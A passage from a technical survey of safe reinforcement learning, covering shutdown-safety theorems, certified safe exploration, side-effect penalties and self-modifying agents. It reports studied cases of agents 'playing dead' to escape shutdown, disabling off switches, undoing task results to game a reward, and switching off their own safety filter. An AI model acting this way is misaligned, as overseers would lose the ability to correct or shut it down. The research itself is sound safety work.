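R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next states. W is the least effort needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where moving probability between two states takes more effort the further apart they are. The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. Two decision processes are within δ of each other if every state in either has a counterpart in the other within δ.

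The stability theorem shows that for any (N, ε)-safe process there is a distance δ such that every process within δ of it is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that no other state in the new process is within √δ of a shutdown state. The agent may then take up to one step longer on average to shut down, and the guarantee covers only policies within ε/2 of optimal, rather than ε.

Gunter and colleagues point out several limits. The permitted change δ may be too small to matter in practice. The agent may resist shutdown or do harm before it shuts down. Adding a tiny chance of shutdown to every step also makes a process formally safe. If that chance is one in a million, the agent shuts down after a million steps on average, whatever it does in the meantime. The theorem also assumes that the agent comes close to maximizing the known reward, so it doesn't cover an agent that learned a different goal in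 training.

The condition about nearby states is essential. Gunter and colleagues construct an environment with an extra state that closely resembles shutdown, but one action in it earns a tiny reward and has a small chance of letting the agent out. Every move that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this state. The new environment can be arbitrarily close to the old one under the metric, yet near-optimal agents never shut down. They "play dead", behaving as before until they seem to be off, and become active again much later.

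In this construction no policy can reach the real shutdown state, so the failure lies in both the agent and the environment, as if someone had replaced a robot's off switch with a sleep button. If a sleeping robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of waking at each step, an inspector who watches it for 100 steps has about a 90% chance of never seeing it wake.

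## Agents that must learn which states are safe

Engineers need a model of what each action leads to before they can compute a kernel or build a filter. A rover on unmapped ground doesn't have one, but it can collect data and build a certified set of the states it can prove safe from the data and some assumptions. If the assumptions hold, every state in the set is safe, but many safe states may be missing from it. The set also changes as data arrive, although the ground stays the same.

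### Growing a safe set

Suppose a rover can measure how firm the ground is. Ground with a firmness above 0 will carry it, and firmness changes by at most 1 per metre. At its starting point the rover measures 3, with an error of at most 0.5, so the true value is at least 2.5. The firmness must then be at least 1.5 one metre ahead and at least 0.5 two metres ahead, so the rover can certify both places as safe. Three metres ahead the firmness could be as low as −0.5, so the rover may not go there yet.

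The rover drives to the two-metre mark and measures the firmness there repeatedly, until its estimate is 1.2 with an error of at most 0.1. The firmness three metres from the start must then be at least 0.1, so that place is certified too. But if the last metre includes a step that the rover can drive down but not up, the rover should stay where it is unless it knows another way back, however firm the ground below.

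Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeMDP:

1. Start with a set of states that are certainly safe and between which the agent can move without leaving the set. One state where the agent can stay is enough.
2. From the measurements so far, calculate a range for each state that very probably contains its true safety value.
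3. Mark a state s as safe if l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some certified state s′. Here l(s′) is the lower end of the range at s′, d is the distance between the two states, L is the most that the value can change per unit of distance, and h is the threshold.
4. Certify a marked state only if the agent can reach it from the certified set in one move and can return to that set through marked states.
5. Among the certified states where a measurement might expand the set, travel to the one with the widest range. Measure there and go back to step 2.

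Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can choose, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After finitely many measurements, it has also certified, up to a chosen accuracy, every state that any learner could certify from the same start without risk. These can be far fewer than all the safe states. For example, the rover never certifies a firm plateau behind a belt of soft ground, because it can't cross the belt.

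The proof assumes that the agent knows where each move leads and is uncertain only about the safety values. It also relies on the limit on how fast these values change. Turchetta and colleagues point out that without some assumption of this kind, no learner can ensure that every state it visits is safe, because it could infer nothing about the next place from a measurement in the current one.

### The way back

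The requirement that an agent be able to return comes from Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Earlier exploration algorithms assumed that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and so can undo every mistake. This assumption is false for a crashed helicopter or a skier in a valley without a lift. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call an exploration policy safe if an agent recalled at a random moment can get home with at least a chosen probability.

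This criterion can rule out states that are in the viability kernel. A rover stuck in a crater may remain undamaged forever, and so never fail, but it can't get home. If the five-state vehicle's home is the Road, the criterion rules out even its safest state, the Dock, because the vehicle can never leave the Dock. An agent with a complete model would have no reason to avoid the Dock. But in unknown territory, a way back to a familiar place is often the only proof an agent has that it can stay safe, and an agent that gets stuck also stops learning.

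Moldovan and Abbeel show that three simpler safety criteria don't work. One requires only that some way back exist in every environment the agent considers possible. This fails if the way back is equally likely to be the upper or the lower path and the wrong one is fatal, because a way back exists but the agent doesn't know which path it is. Another criterion averages the possible environments into one. Suppose a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged environment, it opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying would eventually get out. In the real environment, the agent has a 50% chance of being locked in permanently.

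The third criterion labels states or actions as safe. When designers accept some risk, such labels fail, as they did for the robot and its shortcuts, because the total risk depends on how often the agent repeats an action. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of policies.

They also prove that deciding whether any policy meets their criterion is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems quickly. Their method instead enforces a stricter condition that is easy to compute. They tested it in a simulation of a rover on 2 km² of Martian terrain. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never leave. These are the results after 15,000 steps:

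| Required probability of getting home | Information gained about the terrain |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

Without the requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than half as much as it did under even the most cautious setting. A requirement of 100% could not be met, because uncertainty about the terrain always left some chance of getting stuck.

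Turchetta and colleagues later tested SafeMDP on a smaller patch of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. In 525 rounds, it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that didn't check for a way back soon got stuck. Another, which didn't account for slopes, tried to drive onto ground that was too steep. These runs used narrower ranges than the proof requires and settings tuned to the terrain, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

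### Proofs with blanks to fill in

Newer methods relax the assumption that the agent knows the effects of its actions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu et al., 2025) keeps most of the model but leaves some quantities unspecified. Experts prove in advance that a controller is safe for all values of these quantities within certain bounds, and the agent tightens the bounds as it operates.

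One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. Let B be the hardest braking the controller can command. The train can rely on a deceleration of θ_low·B − φ_high, where θ_low is a lower bound on θ and φ_high an upper bound on φ. At speed v, it therefore needs a distance of

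v² / 2(θ_low·B − φ_high)

With v = 20 m/s, B = 8 m/s² and, for simplicity, φ_high = 0, an agent that knows only that its brakes deliver at least half of the braking it commands needs 50 m to stop. Once measurements show that they deliver at least 90%, it needs about 28 m. The framework requires that tighter bounds can only add safe states, so learning never removes a state's certificate.

Each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designers set a limit on the total risk, such as one in a million, and every update adds to that total. Once the total reaches the limit, the bounds stop improving, but the agent can keep relying on them.

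The agent must also choose which measurements to use, and how much weight to give each, before it has access to their values. If it measured the same quantity 100 times and kept only the most favourable result, that result would be too optimistic by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. The agent can't reuse a measurement in a later control step either.

Some knowledge goes out of date as the train moves. If the track's slope is unknown but changes only gradually, a measurement bounds the slope under the train, and this bound loosens with every metre the train travels. How close the train may come to its stopping point therefore depends partly on where it last measured the slope.

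The agent can learn both how to drive and how to use its risk budget, and neither policy can break the guarantee. However, the guarantee holds only if experts write a model with the right unknowns and realistic assumptions about measurement noise.

### Treating ignorance as failure

Dyna-SAuR, a method by Eisele and colleagues, learns its model from data instead of using a hand-written one. It trains seven neural networks to predict the next state. Where the networks disagree, there is too little data to trust their predictions. The method then trains a safety filter inside the learned model to avoid both failures and these uncertain regions. The agent collects more data with the filter on. These data improve the model and shrink the uncertain regions, so the next filter can be less strict.

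They tested the method on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each. In the first, a cart had to reach a position near the end of its track while balancing a pole. The initial data came from far from this position, so the certain region had to grow a lot before the cart could get there. The cart succeeded, with at most one failure per run. In the second task, a two-legged robot had to walk without falling or jumping too high. Across both tasks, the agents failed at least a hundred times less often than agents trained with three other methods. One of those methods, which had no safety mechanism, earned more reward.

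The method needed 30,000 steps of initial data for the cart and 4 million for the walking robot. Controllers without safety constraints collected these data, and the failure counts exclude any failures during that collection. The certain region also grew less for the walking robot, whose performance soon levelled off. Eisele and colleagues name the region's slow expansion in complex systems as a limitation.

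For the cart, they also checked whether the networks were accurate when their predictions agreed. In two slices of the state space, every prediction they tested within the certain region had an error below 0.01. The region where predictions were accurate was considerably larger than the certain region. This supports the method on a system with four state variables. But the filter is also learned and covers only about the next 100 steps, so there is no proof of permanent safety.

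### Learning from a fixed record

MoViL, the method in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applies the deletion procedure to a log of what an earlier policy did, instead of exploring. A state survives a pass if enough of the actions logged there (at least 10% in most tests) led without a violation to states that had survived the previous pass. A neural network extends these results to similar states. If the log contains n safe steps after a recorded state, the method also keeps that state for the first n passes.

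If the log comes from five-state vehicles that always drove forward, it contains no example of a vehicle going back, so the method deletes the Slide, the Ledge and the Road, and only the Dock remains. This is the safe set of the policy that produced the log. If the logged vehicles had chosen at random among all their actions, the method would also have kept the Road and the Ledge, and the result would be the viability kernel. More varied logged behaviour can bring the learned set closer to the kernel.

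The accompanying theorem applies to actions with deterministic results. It shows that if the estimates are accurate enough, the learned set contains only states in the kernel and includes every region where the logging policy always had at least a certain minimum chance of staying. The theorem does not guarantee that the set includes a state whose only way out of danger is an action nobody tried. The sepsis records have the same gap for states in which doctors usually stopped treatment.

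In a test with a simulated car driving past a round obstacle, the learned set overlapped 99.3% with a precise numerical solution, and the method wrongly accepted only 0.4% of the unsafe states. The log of 200,000 steps contained steering commands drawn at random or set to the extremes, so it covered the available manoeuvres well, but records of ordinary driving would rarely be as varied.

The researchers also tested MoViL on 17 robot and driving tasks, where it stayed within the cost limit every time. The average cost was 3 to 4% of the limit, though the method aims for zero. When a proposed action fails the safety check, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted cost out of ten candidates, even if it also fails the check. The prediction assumes that the logging policy takes over afterwards.

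### What an agent has to try

An agent that collects its own data doesn't have to learn about every dangerous action. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s about 33 m from the wall, so it must brake at 6 m/s² or more. Its policy selects 4 m/s², and a learned constraint replaces any forbidden action with the closest permitted one. The constraint must permit 6 and forbid everything from 2 up to but not including 6, because those actions are fatal and at least as close to 4 as 6 is. It can wrongly permit 1 m/s², which is also fatal, because 6 is closer to 4 and the car would always choose it instead.

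*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* defines the critical set as the fatal actions that a constraint must exclude. It proves that a constraint produces the best safe version of a given policy exactly when the constraint permits that version's actions and excludes the critical set. An agent can therefore explore by following its own policy under the current constraint, because as long as the constraint wrongly permits a critical action, the policy will lead the agent to take that action and discover the mistake.

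If the mistake is a fatal action, though, the agent may have to crash to find it. In an experiment with the toy spaceship, the agent failed four times in 20 runs totaling 196 steps. The constraint it learned left out 43% of the viable state-action pairs, but the resulting actions differed from the ideal ones by only 2% of the action range on average. When the policy chose actions at random, every fatal action in the kernel was critical, so the agent had to learn the whole boundary.

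The theorem allows for an agent that learns without failing. A constraint can exclude a fatal action either because the agent tried it and failed, or because the agent never had enough evidence to permit it. The second way requires an assumption that lets the agent use evidence from one state to judge another, such as the limit on how fast the rover's ground can change, and it usually excludes some harmless actions as well.

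The critical set also moves with the policy. If the car comes to prefer 1 m/s², the same constraint lets it crash.

### Traps

A trap is an irreversible mistake that the agent can't recognize without risking it, since nothing nearby gives a warning. The rover's soft ground isn't a trap in this sense, because firmness changes gradually and measurements of nearby ground show that it is getting softer.

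Suppose the sealed room that floods has two identical buttons instead of the code, and only one is correct. If the agent presses the left button with probability q, it fails with probability q when the right button is correct and 1 − q when the left button is. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the two rooms the agent fails at least half the time, whatever its learning algorithm. With n buttons, there is always a room in which it fails with probability at least 1 − 1/n, so no learner is safe in all of these rooms.

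An agent that refuses all unfamiliar actions avoids some traps, but not this one, because here doing nothing is also fatal. Even where doing nothing is safe, the agent never finds out which unfamiliar actions were harmless and useful.

Even an excellent learner can't be certain of staying safe. The blog post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* considers an agent that infers what people want from its observations. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays could produce that sequence by flipping bits in the agent's memory, so the probability of disaster over its lifetime is above zero. The post treats this risk as acceptable. The example is a reason not to require a probability of exactly zero, but it gives no reason to think that such agents are dangerous in practice.

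### What an adviser adds

Somebody who already knows the right button can save the agent from having to guess. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has one extra action available at every step, which is to let an adviser choose. The method's developer explains it in the discussion below the post on value learning. The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the adviser:

- The adviser never falls into a trap and never lets anyone corrupt the advice or the reward signal.
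- In every situation, the adviser has at least some small chance of taking the best action.

The agent starts with a range of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser, and drops those that become too unlikely. It acts on its own only if it is confident enough that the adviser might have done the same; otherwise it delegates to the adviser. As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, it has to be more cautious before acting alone, and in the setting with finitely many states its performance approaches the best possible.

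One participant in the discussion suspected that the agent merely repeats what it has seen a human adviser do, and that all its safety comes from this. The developer replied that the agent generalizes, so it doesn't have to see the adviser act in exactly the same state. If the adviser takes the best action only 1% of the time, an agent that couldn't generalize would need to delegate about 100 times on average to see it once. The suspicion is still partly right, because the agent's knowledge of where the traps are comes entirely from the adviser.

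The first assumption is also demanding. The developer wants to relax it because an advanced AI system might have to prevent disasters that its human adviser couldn't. One version of the method allows the adviser a small chance of causing lasting harm. For environments more complicated than a finite decision process, the developer suggests assuming that the adviser never strays too far from the best course, measured by the time it would take to get back. This again requires that there be a way back. Another participant objected that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. The developer answered that most actions that look reasonable have no very important irreversible consequences. That is plausible for everyday decisions, but the guarantee matters most for the actions that do have such consequences.

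### Past policies and future ones

Two identical rovers that start at the same point and drive off in opposite directions have the same viability kernel, but after an hour they have different certified sets. The difference can be large. In their Mars test, Turchetta and colleagues compared SafeMDP with a version that certified states by the same standard but always measured where it was most uncertain, even if the result couldn't expand the set. In the same number of rounds, this version explored only a small part of the area SafeMDP covered.

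The difference disappears if the agent keeps exploring in the right way. SafeMDP's final certified set depends on the terrain, the starting set, the assumptions and the chosen accuracy, and hardly at all on the order of the measurements. With a fixed log, the difference remains, because computation cannot reveal the result of an untried action that resembles nothing in the log.

A SafeMDP certificate establishes only that a way back exists, so it doesn't depend on the agent's future policy. A filter can then keep any later policy to certified states. Constraints that exclude only the critical set do depend on the future policy. Dyna-SAuR's filter is an intermediate case. It is meant to work for any policy, but nobody can train it against all of them, so Eisele and colleagues train it on the latest policy with added noise and on pure noise. It may be less reliable for a policy that behaves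 very differently from those it was trained on.

An agent's next policy also determines what data it collects, and therefore which states it will later certify as safe, though it can't change which states the agent can certify from its present data. An agent that never leaves its starting set will only ever certify the states it can judge from there.

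## Penalties based on what the agent could still do

A designer who specifies a failure set may leave something out. For example, a designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room may remember the walls but forget the vase in its path. Researchers call breaking the vase a side effect. Some have tried to prevent side effects without listing them, by penalizing an agent for changing what it can still reach. Breaking the vase rules out every later task that needs a vase, while walking around it rules out almost nothing.

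To build such a penalty, the designer picks a baseline state to compare with the current one and a measure of how far the two differ. The agent then maximizes its task reward minus a multiple of that difference. Unlike a constraint, a penalty allows exceptions. A robot making an omelette can still break eggs if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

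R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps that π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 1, R is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching y. The penalty for being in state s, compared with a baseline b, is the average loss of reachability over all n states:

d(s; b) = (1/n) Σₓ max { R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 }

Suppose the five-state vehicle starts on the Road, the baseline is the Road, and γ is 1:

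| Current state | States still within reach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Dock | 4/5 |
| Road | all five | 0 |
| Ledge | all five | 0 |
| Slide | Slide, Crash | 3/5 |
| Crash | Crash | 4/5 |

The formula penalizes parking in the Dock almost as heavily as crashing, because the vehicle can't leave either state and the formula contains no failure set. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.69 for the Dock and 0.72 for Crash. The penalty for the Ledge is 0.04, since the Dock and the Road are each one step further away.

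A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, would give any irreversible action the maximum penalty, whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred. A robot that has to break something for its task would then have no reason to spare the rest.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which the agent never actually pursues. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under the i-th of them after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing:

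Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent maximizes R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s), where R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the vehicle on the Road, doing nothing means staying. Suppose one auxiliary function pays 1 for the first arrival in the Dock, the other pays 1 for the first arrival on the Slide, and γ is 0.9:

| Action | Best value for the Dock goal | Best value for the Slide goal | Penalty |
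|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| back | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| forward | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The scale is 1.71. With λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, going back costs 0.36 and going forward 0.07.

Half of the penalty for going forward is for getting closer to the Slide. Relative reachability penalizes only losses of ability, but attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that would be switched off if it did nothing can gain ability by preventing the shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation that compared the agent with one that had done nothing from the start. Agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for both losses and gains did not. However, penalizing gains also discourages an agent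 from making improvements that people would want.

### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began. It makes sense if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise the penalty also covers changes the agent didn't cause, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Changes that would have happened anyway no longer count against the agent, but the effects of finishing its task do count, for as long as they last.

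The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The agent receives a penalty once for each action, and undoing the action later does not cancel the penalty.

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares:

| Task | Unwanted behaviour | Where it occurred |
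|---|---|---|
| Walk past a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a customer | taking the sushi off the belt | relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline |
| Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt | collecting the reward, then putting the vase back | most measures with the inaction baseline |
| Get past a box | pushing it into a corner for good | the simple return-to-baseline measure, with every baseline |

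Relative reachability and attainable utility avoided all three behaviours with the stepwise baseline.

That baseline can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken in the baseline too. Researchers therefore simulate what would happen next from both the actual state and the baseline state, usually assuming the agent does nothing more. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that this misjudges any action that is part of a sequence. For example, a robot about to jump would be judged as if it couldn't prepare for its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead, which would make the penalty depend on that policy.

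*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where the choice of baseline matters. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase would break if it then did nothing. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent later closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. With the inaction baseline it does have a reason, because the outcome is compared with one where the door was never opened.

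But the inaction baseline also led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Undoing an effect is good if the effect was only a means to the task, but bad if it was the task's goal. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved. One proposal is to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent for as long as its task stays done, but they object that this would give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, which would end the reward.

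All of this assumes that the agent can do nothing, and that doing nothing is a sensible default. The five-state vehicle can't stay on the Ledge. If its designer made "forward" the default there, the stepwise baseline would give no penalty for driving onto the Slide. Doing nothing is also a poor default for a driver on a winding road, because the car will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee in it.

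Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reply that a baseline represents what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, and is used to filter out harm the agent didn't cause. This works for a cleaning robot but not for an agent that has taken control of a moving car, because the agent is there to prevent the crash that would happen if it did nothing.

### What the agent could do and what it will do

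The only policies in the formulas are the best policy for each target state or auxiliary goal and the default policy that defines inaction. A designer can therefore calculate the penalty for a given state and baseline without knowing which policy the agent will follow.

Like the viability kernel, reachability describes only what an agent could do. In the example with γ = 1, a vehicle that always drives forward gets no penalty for moving onto the Ledge, because it could still turn round and drive to the Dock, even though it won't. The penalty comes only once the vehicle is on the Slide and can't go back. A vehicle that plans ahead may turn back to avoid that penalty, but only if the penalty outweighs what it would gain by going on.

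Turner and colleagues calculate an example in which the penalty is far too small. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent is on, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch next. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, although the agent's real alternative was shutdown, which is worth almost nothing. In tests, an agent whose penalty used only this one-step comparison disabled the switch. Simulating several steps of inaction makes the penalty much larger, because the simulated agent is then shut down.

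Turner and colleagues ask what the agent could do because they assume that designers often specify the wrong reward, notice the mistake and correct it. After the correction, the agent will pursue a different goal, so it matters whether that goal is still achievable. If a factory robot has already smashed an expensive machine, correcting its reward function will not restore the machine. On this view, "the agent could achieve this goal" means that the agent would achieve it if its designers told it to. That justifies ignoring the agent's present policy, provided that the designers notice the mistake in time and can still correct the agent.

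The designers don't know which goal they will eventually give the agent, but Turner and colleagues argue that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. Spilt paint, for instance, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. In their gridworlds, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary functions were enough to prevent side effects, although none described those side effects. But when the penalty's scale, λ, was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to achieve anything else, so the penalty there equalled λ and the net reward was 1 − λ.

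### From grids to larger problems

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, and a world with a million states has a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues call the exact measure intractable beyond gridworlds.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method rewards the agent for being able to carry out a randomly chosen future task, but only to the extent that an agent following the default policy could have done so too. In deterministic worlds it creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and they prove that it gives the agent no reason to interfere with events such as the customer's meal. In a puzzle with two boxes, an ordinary agent caused two side effects per episode, an agent using the exact method caused none, and an agent using a neural network approximation caused 0.53. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. The agent using the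 approximation caused 1.04 side effects, compared with three for the ordinary agent.

### Inconsistency over time

Turner's first account of attainable utility preservation, the 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, includes a proof that the agent evaluates a given plan consistently as it carries the plan out. Stuart Armstrong's July 2020 post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* describes an inconsistency that this proof doesn't cover. It argues that under all three baselines, the penalty can make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Such restrictions can lower the penalty because it is defined by the agent's own potential actions.

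A lower penalty therefore does not always mean a smaller effect on the world. This weakens the case for treating the penalty as a policy-independent measure of safety, because the penalty depends partly on the agent's own later restrictions.

### Comparing states of the world

The inconsistency comes from taking the maximum over the agent's policies. A measure that compares only states of the world, and not what the agent could do in them, is an ordinary reward function and doesn't have this problem. In 2017, Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the world with how it would be if nobody had switched the agent on.

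A measure of how much the state has changed doesn't capture how the change affects what the agent can do later. Moving a vase across a room may change more coordinates than cracking it. An agent that learns a password alters almost nothing physical but can then do much more. Someone also has to choose which features to count and how much weight to give each, which brings back part of the work of specifying a failure set.

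Lindner and colleagues use a chemical plant to illustrate the difficulty. The plant's controller receives a penalty based on the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a large amount of harmless oxygen. Changing the strength of the penalty doesn't help, because a strong penalty shuts the plant down and a weak one doesn't change the choice of reaction.

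Chaotic environments also cause trouble. Almost any action eventually changes the weather somewhere, so a detailed comparison of world states penalizes nearly everything the agent does. Lindner and colleagues discuss two partial remedies: describing the world more coarsely, and comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single predicted histories. Measures of ability should have less trouble with chaos, since most goals are usually still achievable in different weather, but they too can give weight to abilities that nobody cares about.

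Turner argues in a 2018 post that trying to measure "effects on the world" is the basic mistake. An agent penalized for all effects has a reason to stop other people from causing any, and an agent penalized only for its own has a reason to get others to do its work. Measuring the agent's abilities avoids having to decide who caused what. It also captures gains in power, because an agent that becomes better at achieving almost any goal changes many attainable utilities at once. Turner proves that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve at least one other.

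That is a good argument for measuring abilities, but it leaves open whose abilities to measure. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, and aims instead to protect those of the person the agent is supposed to care for. Protecting the agent's options often protects the person's too, as with the vase, but an agent can also harm someone without affecting anything it could use itself. Lindner and colleagues note that a designer can choose auxiliary functions that reflect what people value, but this again requires the designer to specify those values well.

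### Tests with language models

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps the form of the penalty but drops the calculation of what the agent could achieve. It makes the penalty one of five objectives in strict order of priority. In the single-step version, the penalty is the average change in the expected scores of the predicted state, where one score might be whether the off switch still works, and computing it doesn't involve a search for the best policy. The work is theoretical, and its guarantees assume that the higher-ranked objectives are specified well enough to override the task reward.

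Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested a penalty of this form on language-model agents. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, score each proposed action a and a cautious default a₀, such as doing nothing. The penalty is Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|, where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The method then adjusts the strength of the penalty after every step:

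λ_new = λ_old + η (loss − α)

Here α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 5% and each violation counts as a loss of 1, it takes 19 harmless steps to reverse the increase in λ from a single violation.

In a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that Overman and Bayati had deliberately made malicious. In text-based games that track unethical acts, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward. The violation rate came close to the target in both experiments. Overman and Bayati also prove that the long-run rate stays within the target for any sequence of situations, if a cautious enough setting makes the agent safe.

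The guarantee doesn't require knowledge of the agent's future policy, because the penalty adapts to what the agent does. But like a limit on expected cost, the guarantee covers only an average, and λ rises only after someone has observed a violation.

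## Agents that change their own policy

So far, the state has described the agent's situation, and the policy has been separate, something developers could change by retraining the agent. An agent that can rewrite its own program can also change its policy by acting. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, argue that this ability is hard to avoid in a complex environment, because an agent without access to its own code might still change it by influencing its operator or exploiting a bug. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, count it as self-modification when a Mars rover hits a rock and damages its computer, because the rover will act differently afterwards.

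Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in their model. Q-learning and Sarsa change which action the agent takes in each state, but by a fixed rule, so the agent still follows a single policy that maps histories to actions. That policy changes only when something replaces the rule.

### One future for each pair

Gunter and colleagues point out that a changing policy can be modelled as a fixed one if the state includes the contents of the agent's memory. The agent's program is stored in memory too, so it can become part of the state. Suppose the five-state vehicle can run one of three programs:

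| Program | On the Road | On the Ledge | Safe starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | back | back | Dock, Road, Ledge |
| Forward | forward | forward | Dock |
| Switching | stay, and install the forward program | back | Dock |

A state is now a pair of the vehicle's situation and its current program, such as (Road, cautious) or (Road, forward). From (Road, switching), the vehicle goes to (Road, forward), then (Ledge, forward), (Slide, forward) and (Crash, forward). The switching program never drives forward itself, so it would pass a check of its driving alone.

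Each of the 15 pairs has exactly one successor. Aubin remarked that viability and invariance coincide when futures are unique, so the same five pairs are safe for some policy and for every policy. If chance is involved, each pair still has a single failure probability.

Safety is then a property of a world that contains the policy, so an inspector who certifies (Road, cautious) still has to read the program. Checking every pair is also impossible for realistic programs, because a 1,000-byte program has 8,000 bits and so about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible versions for each physical state.

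### Edits as choices

The switching program's edit was fixed in advance. Suppose instead that nobody knows which program the vehicle will install. With each move, it also picks the cautious or the forward program to make the next move. The pairs now have several possible futures, and the two kernels differ again:

| Pair | Safe for some sequence of edits | Safe for every sequence of edits |
|---|---|---|
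| (Dock, either program) | yes | yes |
| (Road, cautious) | yes | yes |
| (Road, forward) | yes | no |
| (Ledge, cautious) | yes | no |
| (Ledge, forward) | no | no |

From (Road, forward), the vehicle can still avoid the crash by installing the cautious program as it drives onto the Ledge. From (Ledge, forward) it can't, because a new program takes over only when the vehicle is already on the Slide.

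The original question now applies to the policy for making edits. But the running program decides each edit, so anyone who knows that program completely, including its rule for edits, can again work out a single future for each pair. Treating edits as free choices makes sense when this rule is unknown or too complicated to predict. It means judging safety by the worst case among all the programs the agent could install.

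It can also be unclear which actions are edits. Tětek and colleagues note that if an agent is physically part of its environment, there may be no clear boundary between the two, and so no clear definition of self-modification.

### Keeping the filter in place

A safety filter works for any policy, so an agent behind one can rewrite its program freely as long as the filter stays in place. Suppose the vehicle on the Road can switch its filter off while staying where it is. The filter checks only whether the next state is in the viability kernel. The Road is in the kernel, so the filter allows the vehicle to switch the filter off.

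Recording in the state whether the filter is on doesn't solve this. With the filter off, the vehicle on the Road still has a policy that avoids the crash, so (Road, filter off) is in the kernel too. The designer has to protect the filter with an extra rule. One option is to count a state as a failure if the filter is off and some policy could lead to a crash. The vehicle could then switch its filter off only in the Dock.

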